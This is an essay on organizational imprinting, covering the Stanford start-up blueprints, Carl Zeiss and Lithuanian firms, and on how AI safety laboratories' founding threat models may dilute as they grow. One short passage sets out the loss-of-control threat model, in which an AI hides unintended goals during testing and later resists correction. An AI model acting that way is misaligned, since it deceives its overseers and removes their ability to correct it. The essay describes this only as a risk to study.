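# Founder imprinting and the dilution of founding threat models as AI safety organizations grow

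## Imprinting, threat models and what dilution means

In organizational imprinting, an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is open to influence, and keeps them after those surroundings change. Sociologists and management scholars have studied imprinting since the 1960s, mostly in commercial firms. It is also relevant to AI safety organizations, meaning those whose founders cited the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for starting them. Some of these organizations now build the kind of system that worried their founders, so it matters whether the original worry survived their growth.

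In a hypothetical laboratory of forty people, nearly everyone joined because they accepted one account of how AI could go badly wrong, and an argument about that account over lunch can change the research plan. Ten years later, the laboratory employs four thousand people, including lawyers, salespeople, and hundreds of engineers from ordinary machine learning jobs who may find the founding account convincing, exaggerated or irrelevant to their work. The mission statement has not changed, but neither it nor the headcount is enough to tell whether the account still shapes what the laboratory does.

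This question arises in different forms for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which develops the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is a useful comparison because it has stayed small.

### Why early structures last

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made the founding argument of this field in his 1965 chapter *Social Structure and Organizations*. A later printing of the essay, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), opens with its core claim that types of organization have a history, and that this history determines part of their present structure. Founders have to build with the workers, capital and technology available in their period, and with its ideas about how to run organizations.

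To show this, Stinchcombe sorted industries by the period in which their form of organization arose and compared their workforces in the mid-twentieth century. Farming and retail trade, which are older than the factory, still relied on unpaid family labour. Industries that arose with the factory and the railway had moved to paid officials and clerks, and the youngest industries employed more trained professionals in their upper ranks. His other well-known example is American university fraternities, which appeared in three waves, decades apart, each drawing on different colleges and different groups of students. According to *Imprinting*, in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, a good deal of historical evidence fits this pattern, with organizations from the same period and region resembling one another disproportionately.

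Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an early structure might last. It may remain the most efficient way of doing the job. Tradition, vested interests and ideology may protect it, and these forces grow stronger once an organization has succeeded enough to survive. Or the organization may face so little competition that it never has to be better than the alternatives. The last reason gives some grounds to expect AI safety organizations to differ, since a research institute funded by donations can keep an unfashionable structure longer than a company that has to compete with rivals to sell its models.

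Talking About Organizations' podcast guide *Social Structure & Organizations* points out that founding contexts vary too much for Stinchcombe's model to be deterministic. Stinchcombe's chapter also introduced the "liability of newness", the higher risk of failure that new kinds of organization face while their members are still working out roles and relationships. Many founding structures disappear along with their organizations, so a study of survivors will miss them.

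*The Impact of Socialist Imprinting and Search on Resource Change* (Kriauciunas and Kale, 2006) retells an example of firm-level imprinting from American electronics. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Department of Defense was the largest buyer of semiconductors and paid its suppliers their costs plus a margin. Firms founded in those years concentrated on research and development. When private customers who wanted low prices became the main buyers, new firms concentrated on cheap manufacturing. The capabilities a firm acquired at founding affected how well it did in the next period. Founders also shape a firm through the people and equipment they choose and through their own values. They often bring a blueprint, an initial model of how the organization should select, motivate and coordinate its people.

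### A stricter definition

By the 2000s researchers were using "imprinting" for almost any influence of the past. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik narrowed the term in *Imprinting* (2013), a literature review. In their definition, an organization goes through a sensitive period, a short transition when it is unusually easy to shape. During that period it comes to reflect prominent features of its environment, and it keeps those features even when the environment later changes significantly.

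The third part is easy to overlook. If a laboratory still professes its founders' fear of AI after fifteen years, but governments, donors and job applicants now share that fear, its persistence is not evidence of an imprint, because the laboratory's surroundings reward the view. Only cases in which the surroundings came to reward something else are informative.

Marquis and Tilcsik distinguish imprinting from path dependence and cohort effects. In path dependence, an early event, often a small accident, sets off a chain in which each step makes the next more likely. A laboratory might work on language models because one early employee happened to know them, and the tools it accumulates each year might then make switching harder. In imprinting, an organization absorbs conspicuous features of its environment while it is open to them. This process does not start from an accident or need a chain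 of later steps. A cohort effect is a resemblance among organizations that began in the same period. Imprinting can produce one, but so can other causes, and a single organization may carry an imprint that none of its contemporaries share.

Founding is the most obvious sensitive period, but Marquis and Tilcsik argue that such periods can recur, for instance at a merger or a stock-market listing, and that each may leave a new layer without erasing the old ones. A laboratory could therefore keep a charter from its years on donations alongside a planning process from the year it first sold a product. Kriauciunas and Kale used the same reasoning in their study of firms in Lithuania. Ten of their 67 firms dated from before 1940, but the researchers treated these as newly imprinted by the socialist system, because war had usually suspended their operations and the state had then nationalized them.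 Romanelli and Tushman (1994) give a reason why change might come in such bursts. Organizations develop shared understandings that support their established pattern of activity, and on this theory breaking the pattern takes radical change across most activities at once.

### Persistence, decay and amplification

An imprint can persist, fade or grow in its effects, and Marquis and Tilcsik allow for all three.

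Kriauciunas and Kale studied how socialist imprints persisted in Lithuanian firms a decade after central planning ended. In 2000 and 2001 they approached 195 firms founded in 1986 or earlier, and about a third replied. Managers reported on changes in six areas: quality assurance, training, wages, marketing, technology and product lines. They rated how successfully each change had prepared the firm for a market economy and gave the reasons for it. If quality, productivity and cost were minor reasons, Kriauciunas and Kale inferred a strong socialist market imprint. Each additional point of imprint on a five-point scale was associated with a success score about 1.8 points lower, where the average score was 16. A separate imprint from socialist rules and labour relations had no statistically reliable effect. They attribute this to those institutions changing more slowly than markets, so that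 old habits did less harm there.

Firms that contracted for assistance from Western Europe or North America tended to report more successful change, and this assistance also weakened the effect of the market imprint. Fewer than one in five changes, however, involved a partner from a market economy.

This evidence has weaknesses. Kriauciunas and Kale could not observe the firms at founding, so they inferred the imprint from the motives that managers reported years later, and they took the ratings of success from the same surveys. A manager with a low opinion of a reform may well describe both its motives and its success unfavorably. When they split the sample by size, the effects held only among the larger firms. The study is more persuasive on how an imprint might persist. Most employees and managers of the communist era stayed with their firms well into the transition, and Kriauciunas and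 Kale argue that these people carried the socialist norms with them. A laboratory that multiplies its staff a hundredfold is in nearly the opposite situation, because almost all of its employees are newcomers.

In *Strategic Change* (1989), Warren Boeker found that an organization's characteristics at founding shape its first strategy by helping to build an internal consensus around it, and that later conditions influence how far the strategy continues. According to Marquis and Tilcsik, another of his 1989 papers, on the power of departments within firms, found that companies with newer chief executives departed further from the founding strategy. Kriauciunas and Kale cite Boeker for the finding that a founder's longer tenure goes with a stronger and more durable imprint. For AI safety organizations, this suggests looking at who runs them as well as who works there. A founder who is still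 in charge may keep the strategy steady through a lot of hiring, or may be the person who changes it.

Amplification is the least intuitive outcome. Eisenhardt and Schoonhoven (1990), in *Organizational growth*, followed American semiconductor ventures founded between 1978 and 1985. Of the 102 firms they identified, 92 took part and had usable sales figures. Firms grew faster if their founding teams were larger, had worked together before, and had more varied lengths of industry experience. The founding team mattered more than later chief executives did, and the effects of team and market grew over the years. A plausible explanation is that early advantages compound, as when a slightly stronger team wins a better partner and that partner attracts others. However, Eisenhardt and Schoonhoven measured effects on sales, not whether the founders' convictions spread, and a founding team could make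 its company very successful while the company's original purpose faded.

### What a threat model is

A threat model describes how AI could cause serious harm, including which systems would cause it, by what steps, and what would prevent it. The term comes from computer security, where a threat model describes who might attack a system and how. Two common threat models in AI safety differ on nearly every point.

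One threat model concerns loss of control. Training gives a very capable system goals that its developers did not intend. The system behaves well during testing because good behaviour keeps it in use. Once it has enough access to money, computers or other machinery, it pursues its own goals and resists correction, and people can no longer stop it. Someone who holds this view will want methods for giving systems the intended goals, ways to check what goals a system actually has, or a halt to building such systems until those methods exist.

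The other threat model concerns misuse. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the skill asks a system for help, and the system does exactly what they ask. Prevention means training models to refuse, controlling who has access, monitoring use, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Perfect obedience would remove the danger in the loss-of-control account, but it contributes to the danger of misuse.

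Both sets of concerns are called "AI safety", so an organization can move from one to the other without changing its vocabulary. A study of dilution therefore has to specify the founding threat model first, meaning the one the founders gave as a reason for the organization to exist. A laboratory founded on fear of losing control of AI that now spends its safety budget on blocking requests for help with weapons still cares about safety, but its founding threat model may have lost influence.

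Holding a threat model is also a matter of degree. One employee may think a catastrophe is likely, while another may put the chance at one in fifty and consider that enough to justify a career. Any count of "believers" depends on a threshold, and changing the threshold can create or remove an apparent decline.

### Five things that can happen to a founding view

Return to the forty-person laboratory, and suppose that it began with a loss-of-control threat model that 36 of its staff hold.

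Dilution is a fall in the share of staff who hold the founding threat model, caused by hiring people who do not hold it. Suppose 36 of a laboratory's 40 staff hold the model, and the laboratory hires 200 engineers, 20 of whom also hold it. The number of holders rises to 56, but their share falls from nine in ten to under one in four, although nobody has changed their mind. Socialization, the process by which newcomers take up the views and habits of the organization they join, works against dilution. If the older staff persuade enough of the other 180 newcomers, the share recovers.

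Selective exit means that holders of the founding threat model leave at a higher rate than other staff. The following year, 30 people resign from the enlarged laboratory, including 20 of the 56 holders. More than a third of the holders have left, compared with about one in eighteen of the other staff. Identifying selective exit requires comparing these rates. In the original laboratory, nine in ten staff held the view, so roughly nine in ten leavers would have held it by chance alone, and a list of holders who resigned would not have shown selective exit.

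Displacement occurs when staff still hold the founding threat model but it no longer guides decisions about budgets, releases or strategy. The 36 original holders all still work there and are as worried as before, but a new product committee sets the release dates and no one answers the holders' memos.

Updating means that people who held the founding threat model change it because of evidence or argument. The laboratory spends three years looking for a form of deception the founders expected in trained models, finds less than they predicted, and 15 of the original staff conclude that the danger is smaller than they had thought. They may be wrong, but a change of this sort would be a sign that the organization is doing its research honestly, so it would be a mistake to count every lost founding belief as a failure.

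Hardening is the opposite of dilution. The organization comes to hold its founding threat model more strongly than it did at founding, or bases more decisions on it. For example, a laboratory might cancel a profitable product because an experiment turned out much as the founders feared.

| Process | Do the original holders change their minds? | What happens to the share of staff holding the view? | What happens to its influence on decisions? |
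|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | No | Falls through hiring | May hold up if the founders stay in charge |
| Selective exit | No | Falls through departures | Depends on who leaves |
| Displacement | No | May not move | Falls |
| Updating | Yes | Usually falls | Usually falls, with the holders' consent |
| Hardening | They may grow more convinced | Steady or rising | Steady or rising |

An outsider who reads the laboratory's publications and follows the news might notice that papers on loss of control have become rarer, that job advertisements no longer mention it, and that the laboratory has released a model its founders would probably have held back. Every mechanism except hardening could explain these changes. Under dilution, new staff write about what interests them and recruiters write for the applicants they expect. Under selective exit, the people who used to write those papers now work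 elsewhere. Under displacement, they are still at the laboratory but cannot get computing time. Under updating, they have decided that other problems matter more.

The processes also reinforce one another. Displacement gives people who hold the founding threat model a reason to resign, and their resignations leave fewer people to persuade the next group of newcomers. Commercial pressure can drive several processes, since revenue pays for hiring and also makes every delayed release more expensive. Telling the processes apart requires information that outsiders seldom have. Following the same individuals over time would distinguish updating from a change of personnel, and records of who joined and who left would distinguish dilution from selective exit. Comparing what staff think with what managers decide would help identify displacement.

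### What can count as evidence

Three kinds of evidence are at least partly available for real organizations: what they say, what their staff believe, and what they decide and fund.

Official statements are the easiest to find. Charters, safety policies, leaders' essays and job advertisements have dates, so a reader can compare early versions with later ones. But they take little effort to produce and have several audiences. A company may keep a founding phrase because removing it would attract press coverage, or drop one on a lawyer's advice even though its leaders' beliefs have not changed.

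Staff beliefs bear most directly on the question, since dilution, selective exit and updating are all defined by them, but they are also the hardest to observe. Few organizations publish surveys of their own employees' views on risk. The public learns of these views largely from open letters, interviews and the accounts of people who resigned, and those who speak up are unlikely to be representative of their colleagues. Surveys of the wider field can show what a typical recruit from machine learning thinks, but a laboratory attracts some applicants and puts off others, so its staff may hold different views.

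Decisions and spending are harder to fake because they require a company to give something up. Relevant facts include how much computing power a safety team receives, whether a warning has ever delayed a release, and who can overrule whom. The motives can still be unclear. A company may postpone a launch because of danger, a product fault or a lawsuit, and it will tend to give the most flattering reason. A larger safety budget is also ambiguous if the rest of the company has grown faster or if the money has moved to a different threat model.

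When the three kinds disagree, the pattern suggests a cause. If staff remain worried and the charter stands but decisions ignore both, displacement is the natural explanation. If decisions still follow the founding view after most staff have stopped sharing it, the founders' authority or some inherited rule is maintaining that view's influence, and a change of leadership could end it quickly.

### Can a belief be an imprint?

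Research on imprinting deals mostly with structures and practices. Kriauciunas and Kale write that founding conditions have a lasting influence on a firm's structure, strategies and operating practices, and Stinchcombe counted clerks and family workers. A threat model, unlike a wage system, is a belief about the world that evidence can refute. Inertia is a reasonable guess when a practice outlives the conditions that produced it, but a belief may last because it still looks true. Likewise, people who give up a belief may have escaped an inherited habit, given in to commercial convenience, or learned something.

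Some research comes closer to how people in organizations think. Shinkle and Kriauciunas (2012), in *The impact of current and founding institutions on strength of competitive aspirations*, studied how strongly firms in Central European transition economies aimed to compete, and found that founding-period institutions tempered the firms' adaptation to current ones. Kriauciunas and Kale also cite earlier work on managers in socialist economies who changed their thinking in some areas of business but kept the old outlook in others. Boeker's internal consensus and the shared understandings in Romanelli and Tushman's theory are at least partly matters of belief, and Stinchcombe listed ideology among the things that preserve a structure. Still, aspirations are goals and management outlooks are loose collections of habits and assumptions, not definite claims about what a future machine will do.

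The transfer is safest where a founding threat model has been turned into a concrete structure, such as a clause in a charter, a board with the power to stop a release, or a team with its own budget. The imprinting studies cover structures like these, which can reasonably be expected to outlast the circumstances that produced them. They can also outlast the belief behind them; a review board, for example, may keep meeting long after its members have stopped expecting to find anything.

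The case is weaker for the belief itself, though it has some merit. Founding threat models describe events that have not happened, so for years no single observation could settle them, and a belief that evidence tests only loosely leaves more room for tradition and self-interest. Timing offers a partial check. Updating becomes a more likely explanation if views shift among long-serving staff after a striking research result, while a shift that follows a round of hiring or a new investor favors the other explanations. This check is rough because in AI the evidence and the money tend to arrive together. Researchers learn something about the danger from a much more capable model, which also gives the company a new product to sell.

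## How founders leave a lasting mark: Silicon Valley start-ups and Carl Zeiss

For the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies in the 1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton asked the founders of young technology firms in Silicon Valley what they had intended. Researchers who study imprinting usually infer this from what the organization later became. The project compared each founder's original blueprint with the one the chief executive favoured a few years later. More than half of the firms had changed something, so the project offers evidence on what happens to a workforce when leaders abandon the founding model. The history of Carl Zeiss, a German maker of microscopes, covers a much longer period at a single firm whose founding aims lasted.

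### Five blueprints

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) describe in *Labor Pains* how they recruited firms for their study. In 1994, two commercial directories listed 676 Silicon Valley technology companies that had more than ten employees and were no more than ten years old. The researchers wrote to 250 of them, and 109 agreed to take part. Later rounds of recruitment raised the total to 173. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the project sampled larger and younger firms more heavily. Most participants worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors or medical technology, and the typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

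Business and doctoral students interviewed each chief executive, who named the founder best able to describe the company's origins. The students asked that founder what organizational model he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the chief executive about the current one. Two senior researchers then independently coded the transcripts on three dimensions.

The researchers used "attachment" to mean whatever would keep employees at the firm. Some founders wanted a family-like bond, which the researchers labelled "love", while others counted on interesting work or on money. In selection, founders looked for people with the skills for an immediate task, people with long-term potential, or people whose values fitted the company. For coordination and control, they relied on peers and company culture, on professional standards that employees had learned elsewhere, on formal procedures, or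 on their own direct supervision.

These options allow 36 combinations, but about 70 percent of founders gave answers that matched one of just five combinations or differed from one on a single dimension.

| Blueprint | What keeps people | Whom the firm hires | What coordinates the work | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the right skills | Peers and culture | 34% |
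| Commitment | A family-like bond | People who fit | Peers and culture | 13% |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills | The boss's direct oversight | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures | 6% |

Burton (2001), in *The company they keep*, asked why a founding team adopts one model rather than another. The star blueprint probably comes from academic science, which it resembles. Among the project's medical technology and research firms, 42 percent began with it, compared with under 2 percent of the others. The commitment blueprint probably draws on family life and the local legend of Hewlett-Packard, and the engineering blueprint on what engineers learn in professional school.

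The coding method favored the engineering blueprint. Many founders mentioned several considerations, and when none clearly came first, the researchers defaulted to interesting work, skills and peer control, the three answers that make up that blueprint. Its lead in the table may partly reflect this rule. The interviews also recorded what founders believed about organizing, which could differ from what they did.

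### What a founder's model predicts

In *Building the iron cage*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) studied managerial intensity, the amount of managerial and administrative overhead a firm carries. Companies whose founders had a bureaucratic model later carried more overhead than companies whose founders had a commitment model. The founder's model predicted the current level of overhead, but the current chief executive's model did not. This is the best evidence against the possibility that founders, looking back several years, revised their memories to suit what the company had become. If people were fitting their accounts to the present, the chief executive's model should have been the better predictor.

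The same paper reports another effect of starting conditions, that a firm that began with 25 percent more women later had only about 80 percent as much managerial overhead. Baron and colleagues had made no prediction about this effect because existing theories implied different outcomes, so the result needs more caution than the one on blueprints.

*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) found that founders' models also influenced how companies managed their staff, among the first 100 firms. *Founding the future* (Beckman and Burton, 2008) found that in young companies, the founding team's earlier jobs and the functions it first set up limited the makeup of later management teams. A company that starts without a sales executive, for example, may keep building its leadership around other functions.

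The first person to hold a job can also leave a legacy to everyone who holds it afterwards, called a position imprint. Suppose a start-up's first head of marketing is an engineer, who fills the role with technical work and builds relationships to match. A successor with a conventional marketing career then takes over a job that suits someone else. In the evidence on turnover, all successors tended to leave sooner when the first holder had an unusual background for the role. People stayed longest when their background was both conventional for the job and similar to the first holder's. Among people whose background was unusual for the role, those who resembled the first holder also stayed longer, so the firm's own history mattered more than general expectations about who should do such work.

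Position imprints let founders and early staff influence an organization without having to persuade anyone. They also make departures harder to interpret, because a successor may leave quickly over a poor fit with a role that someone quite different designed, rather than over a disagreement with the organization's direction.

### When leaders changed the blueprint

Baron and colleagues could classify both the founder's and the chief executive's model at 153 firms. The commitment model lasted most often, at 15 of 21 firms, followed closely by bureaucracy at 6 of 9. About half of the engineering and star firms kept their models. Twelve of the 50 engineering firms had become bureaucracies, but none of the commitment firms had.

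To study the consequences, Baron and colleagues asked each firm for its annual staff turnover from 1991 onwards. They received usable answers from 101 firms, covering 327 periods of a year or half a year. Average turnover was about 13 percent a year. They then counted how many of the three dimensions differed between the founder's blueprint and the chief executive's. Because turnover was unevenly distributed, with a few very high values, they analysed its square root. Their simplest equation is:

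√(annual turnover in percent) = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

A firm that kept its blueprint therefore has a predicted turnover of about 7 percent a year. Changing one dimension raises this to about 11 percent, and changing all three raises it to about 21 percent. *Labor Pains* gives a gap of only 3.92 points between no change and complete change because it mistakenly squares the combined effect of the three changes (1.98) without first adding the baseline of 2.594. The correct gap is about 14 points, which leaves the direction of the finding unchanged but makes it more important than the paper suggests.

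Differences of this size soon change who works at a company. With steady annual turnover of 13 percent, 57 percent of an original group remains after four years, compared with just under 30 percent when turnover is 26 percent. The relationship between blueprint change and turnover held after controlling for the firm's age, size, industry, venture funding and stock-market status, with the effect per dimension falling only to between 0.52 and 0.65.

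Employee turnover was especially high where leaders replaced a commitment or star blueprint with a mixture that matched none of the five types. Baron and colleagues suggest that founders of commitment and star firms make the strongest implicit promises. Their reasons are that founders often recruit stars through personal connections, and that the founder of a commitment firm is the head of the clan. Moves towards bureaucracy also raised turnover, though less in firms that had started with the engineering blueprint. However, very few firms made each individual transition. In the turnover analysis, only one went from star to bureaucracy, and only one went from bureaucracy to engineering, where turnover fell.

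Causation could also run the other way. The researchers did not know when each blueprint had changed, so a company that was already losing people might have adopted a new one to stop the losses. Baron and colleagues respond with evidence on chief executives. Firms that changed their chief executive had higher turnover, but most of the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for changes of blueprint. This is consistent with new leaders unsettling staff mainly by bringing in a new blueprint, but it does not settle the direction of causation, and they describe their conclusions as suggestive.

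Among firms still run by a founder, 57 percent had changed nothing in their blueprint, compared with 23 percent of firms run by someone else. Yet when a firm did make a large change, turnover was somewhat higher if the first chief executive was still in charge. Baron and colleagues speculate that a founder who breaks the original understanding and stays in charge constantly reminds employees of it, while a newcomer never made the promise. The statistical support is weak, but the idea is useful for organizations whose founders have stayed in charge through a change of direction.

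### Old-guard disenchantment

Baron and colleagues expected the longest-serving employees to leave when a firm's blueprint changed. These employees had learned the old routines and held positions that depended on them, and the firm was now breaking the understanding on which they had joined. The researchers call this explanation old-guard disenchantment.

They also considered a rival explanation in which the newcomers leave. A company's reputation as an employer lags behind changes in its practices, so recruits may arrive expecting the old model, find a different one, and leave within months. This explanation predicts losses among recent hires, whereas the other predicts losses among veterans.

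The firms had not reported departures by length of service, so Baron and colleagues used a single snapshot of how long current employees had been there. Holding recent turnover constant, they found that for each dimension of the blueprint that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower. This fits a pattern in which veterans left, because if two similar firms lose people at the same rate, the one that loses mostly veterans will keep more of its recent hires.

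This is indirect evidence from data with known faults. One version of the questionnaire mistakenly asked for current length of service alongside the previous year's turnover, although the results held up under several ways of handling the error. More seriously, nobody asked the leavers why they left, so "disenchantment" is the authors' interpretation of a pattern in length of service. The turnover figures also don't separate resignations from dismissals, so they would look the same whether veterans quit in disappointment or a chief executive pushed out the founder's allies.

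Firms with higher turnover tended to have weaker revenue growth. Baron and colleagues took the revenue figures from regulatory filings and a commercial directory, which reduces the risk that firms distorted their answers for the study. They treat the analysis as preliminary, and the causation may run the other way, with employees leaving because they expect poor sales.

Growing companies sometimes need a new employment model, but *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (1996) gives some reason to doubt that the change is worth the disruption. The models in the Stanford sample suited the firms' business strategies well at founding, and the match worsened over time as the models changed. If leaders had been steadily correcting their founders' mistakes, the match would probably have improved.

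A later account from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) describes research that Hannan coauthored, which extended the question to company survival and stock-market value. Changing the employment blueprint during a company's first decade hurt its success and growth in market value more than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider did. A new leader slowed stock-price growth for a time but, without a change of blueprint, did not significantly raise the failure rate.

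These findings fit Boeker's evidence that firms with newer chief executives move further from their founding strategy, but they conflict with research on a much wider set of American start-ups. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* uses the premature deaths of founders as a natural experiment, because a death removes a founder for reasons unrelated to plans for the company. Start-ups became less likely to change after losing a founder, especially in a recession. One explanation is that founders are uniquely able to coordinate the resources that change requires. The Stanford results may differ partly because investors often replace a founder in order to change the company, while a founder's death involves no such plan.

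### How Ernst Abbe's aims became part of Carl Zeiss

The Stanford project connects a founder's model with later outcomes but shows little of what happened in between. The Carl Zeiss company's archives, which go back to 1846, show some of the intermediate steps.

Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in the German city of Jena in 1846. He insisted on very high precision and wanted to design microscopes by calculation, while other makers worked by trial and error. The necessary theory did not exist. He recruited a mathematician to develop it, but the man died in 1854 without succeeding, and in 1865 Zeiss approached Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the University of Jena. By 1872 Abbe had worked out a theory of the microscope and used it to redesign the firm's entire range of objectives, the lenses nearest the specimen. He became a co-owner in 1876 and took over leadership of the firm when Zeiss died in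 1888. Although Abbe arrived two decades after the founding, he shaped the firm's move from craft to science, which was a second sensitive period.

Zeiss and Abbe had firm ideas about how to do the work, though no grand theory of organization. Those ideas became part of the company's structure as it grew.

Part of Abbe's lasting influence on Carl Zeiss came from early decisions. Between 1872 and 1889 the workforce grew from fewer than 40 people to more than 350, and work that one craftsman had once done from start to finish had to be divided. Abbe separated design from manufacture, then split design into calculation and technical drawing. He hired specialists for each and later gave them their own offices. Later managers added more of these offices without questioning the division, and the three drawing offices of 1903 had become seven by 1934. The firm also hired by its original standards,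 recruiting 17 scientists, most of them physicists, between 1898 and 1902. The same standards influenced its choice of products. Siegfried Czapski, who succeeded Abbe, explained that the expected profit from a new instrument mattered less than the chance to use and extend the firm's scientific abilities.

Teaching was more personal. Zeiss trained his apprentices himself, and in the mid-1880s he smashed one worker's substandard microscope stands with a hammer. Abbe gathered a circle of young scientists around him. For two years he questioned one of them, Max Fischer, for two hours a day about everything Fischer had done, down to how individual letters were likely to affect their readers. Abbe stopped once he was satisfied that Fischer would handle matters as Abbe himself would have. Fischer and others managed the company after Abbe retired.

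Abbe worked on optical theory, factory organization and business strategy at the same time, and his successors copied both his methods and the breadth of his job. Between 1919 and 1940, members of the management board still contributed to 27 percent of the firm's patents.

Finally, Abbe wrote rules for the firm. In 1891 he transferred ownership to a foundation, whose 122 paragraphs of statutes require at least one scientific expert on the management board, confine the firm to fields that closely link technology with science, and forbid it to enter unrelated businesses even as an investment. Abbe explained that most of these rules put existing practice into writing. By then he had been designing instruments scientifically for two decades and had trained others to do it, so the rules protected habits the staff already had.

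Much of this organization survived the company's division after the Second World War. In 1945 the United States Army moved 77 of the most important staff from Jena to western Germany before Soviet forces took over the city, and the company split into a western and an eastern firm. The western firm started on an empty site, but its managers set up calculation, drawing and measurement units like those in Jena, and again made department heads responsible for a product from research to sales. The eastern firm rebuilt similar units. Forty years after the split, one firm worked in a market economy and the other under central planning, but both still patented in much the same technical fields, with a correlation of 0.93 between their patterns.

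Law alone cannot explain this, because the East German authorities suspended the statutes in 1948. Loyalty to Abbe's rules also seems to have played a part. When the Nazi government ordered changes to the foundation in 1933, the managers formally complained despite being threatened with imprisonment in a concentration camp. In 1947 employees in Jena petitioned to keep the foundation, which helped delay the state's takeover of the firm by a year.

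Some founding features did not last. The firm had begun to centralize some research before the war, and Jena set up central research and development departments in 1946. In the eastern firm's last years, its top management no longer included a scientist. The features that survived best had several mechanisms supporting them at once. Scientific design, for instance, had its own offices, a line of trained successors, leaders who practised it and a legal rule. Because these mechanisms operated together, the case cannot show which mattered most, or whether the rule would have had any effect without the training.

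Zeiss is a single firm that attracts attention because its founders' aims lasted, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such aims last. Other workshops may have had equally determined founders and taught their apprentices just as strictly, but still gone bankrupt. The records are also slanted, because employees chose which documents to keep and several accounts of Abbe come from his assistants and admirers.

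The postwar evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The western firm began with 77 experienced people from Jena, who took their training with them. The split therefore tested whether a way of working could survive the loss of buildings, drawings and a shared government, but not whether it could survive after most of the people had changed. Precision may also have lasted at Zeiss partly because customers kept paying for it. Military customers would have accepted less precision for a lower price, which Abbe refused, but the makers of microscopes and later of semiconductor equipment still needed excellent optics.

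### From employment blueprints to beliefs about danger

The Stanford sample also has a survivorship problem. The researchers could interview only firms that still existed in the mid-1990s, so any company that changed its blueprint and soon collapsed would be missing. That could make the changes look less harmful than they were. In addition, fewer than half of the firms they first approached agreed to take part, and nobody knows whether the others had calmer or more turbulent histories.

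Silicon Valley in the early 1990s was short of engineers, and a dissatisfied employee could find another job nearby. In a region with few employers, veterans might have stayed despite their discontent. Baron and colleagues do not claim that their five types apply outside this population. The leading AI companies share some of its features, including scarce specialists and competitors eager to hire them, so departures may be a fairly sensitive sign of discontent there.

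The largest gap is that these blueprints concern employment, not beliefs about danger. Staff feel the loss of a familiar way of working every day, but they might barely notice a change in the official view of a future catastrophe if their pay, colleagues and projects stayed the same.

An organization's threat model becomes part of its employment blueprint when it recruits people because they hold that model. It is then selecting for fit, as commitment firms do, and the shared belief is part of what keeps people there. If it later hires mainly for engineering skill, it has changed how it selects people, which is one of the three dimensions, even if no one announces the change. Hiring that dilutes the threat model therefore also changes the blueprint, and the early staff may react as the Stanford veterans apparently did. A laboratory that attracted its first researchers with interesting work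 alone would not have promised them a shared belief, so it should see less of a reaction.

If early employees become disenchanted when leaders change an organization's beliefs about danger, as they do when leaders change its employment model, the earliest staff should leave first after such a change. Outsiders can roughly test this by comparing departures by length of service, for example among the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024. Early employees often hold valuable shares and can afford to leave, and they have had more time to tire of the job, so the test should compare departure rates before and after the change for both veterans and recent hires. If recent hires leave faster, they may have joined because of an outdated reputation.

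## How hiring, persuasion and departures change a growing group's views

Departures like those of the Stanford veterans change who still holds a founding threat model, but hiring and persuasion can matter more in a fast-growing organization. Simple arithmetic combining all three shows that when staff numbers double every year, those who hold the founding model can go from a large majority to a minority within two years. Organization theorists have simulated the same processes in more detail, and some of their results contradict this.

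### A model of the share

The model needs five quantities:

- f is the share of staff who hold the founding view.
- g is the yearly growth factor, which is 2 if the organization doubles and 1.1 if it grows by 10%.
- x is the exit rate, the share of staff who leave during the year.
- s is the share of recruits who already hold the view when they join.
- c is the share of remaining non-holders whom colleagues persuade during the year.

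Suppose a laboratory starts the year with N staff. After departures, (1−x)N people remain, of whom (1−x)fN hold the view and (1−x)(1−f)N do not. Persuasion turns a fraction c of the second group into holders. To finish the year with gN staff, the laboratory has to hire (g−1+x)N people, which covers both growth and replacements, and a fraction s of them hold the view on arrival. Adding up the holders and dividing by gN gives:

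next year's share = [(1−x)f + (1−x)c(1−f) + (g−1+x)s] / g

In an invented example, a laboratory has 40 staff, 36 of whom hold the founding view. It doubles in size and loses 10% of its staff every year, and 30% of its recruits already hold the view. In the first year 4 people leave, and if holders and non-holders leave at the same rate, about 32 holders remain. The laboratory then hires 44 people, about 13 of whom hold the view. It now has roughly 46 holders among 80 staff, or 57%.

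| Year | Staff | Share with no persuasion | Share if colleagues persuade 20% of non-holders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 80 | 57% | 58% |
| 2 | 160 | 42% | 46% |
| 3 | 320 | 35% | 42% |
| Long run | | 30% | 40% |

The last row comes from setting next year's share equal to this year's and solving for it:

long-run share = [(1−x)c + (g−1+x)s] / [g − (1−x)(1−c)]

Without persuasion this reduces to s, so the staff end up resembling the recruits however committed the founders were, and growth determines only how soon. Each year the gap between the current share and the recruits' share shrinks to (1−x)/g of its previous size, which is 45% when the laboratory doubles and 82% when it grows by 10%. Surveys of AI researchers can suggest a rough range for s.

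Persuasion raises the long-run share of staff who hold the founding threat model, and it does so far more when the organization grows slowly. If colleagues persuade 20% of those who don't hold it each year, the long-run share is 40% when staff doubles yearly and 63% when it grows by 10%. In a year when a laboratory doubles, 55% of its year-end staff are new hires whom nobody in this model has yet tried to persuade, compared with 18% in a year of 10% growth. Slower growth can also partly reverse the decline. If the laboratory in the table slows to 10% growth after its third year, its share rises from 42% to 57% over the next three years. Anthropic has doubled in size more than nine times, from seven founders to more than 5,000 employees, so the timing of its growth matters as well as the total.

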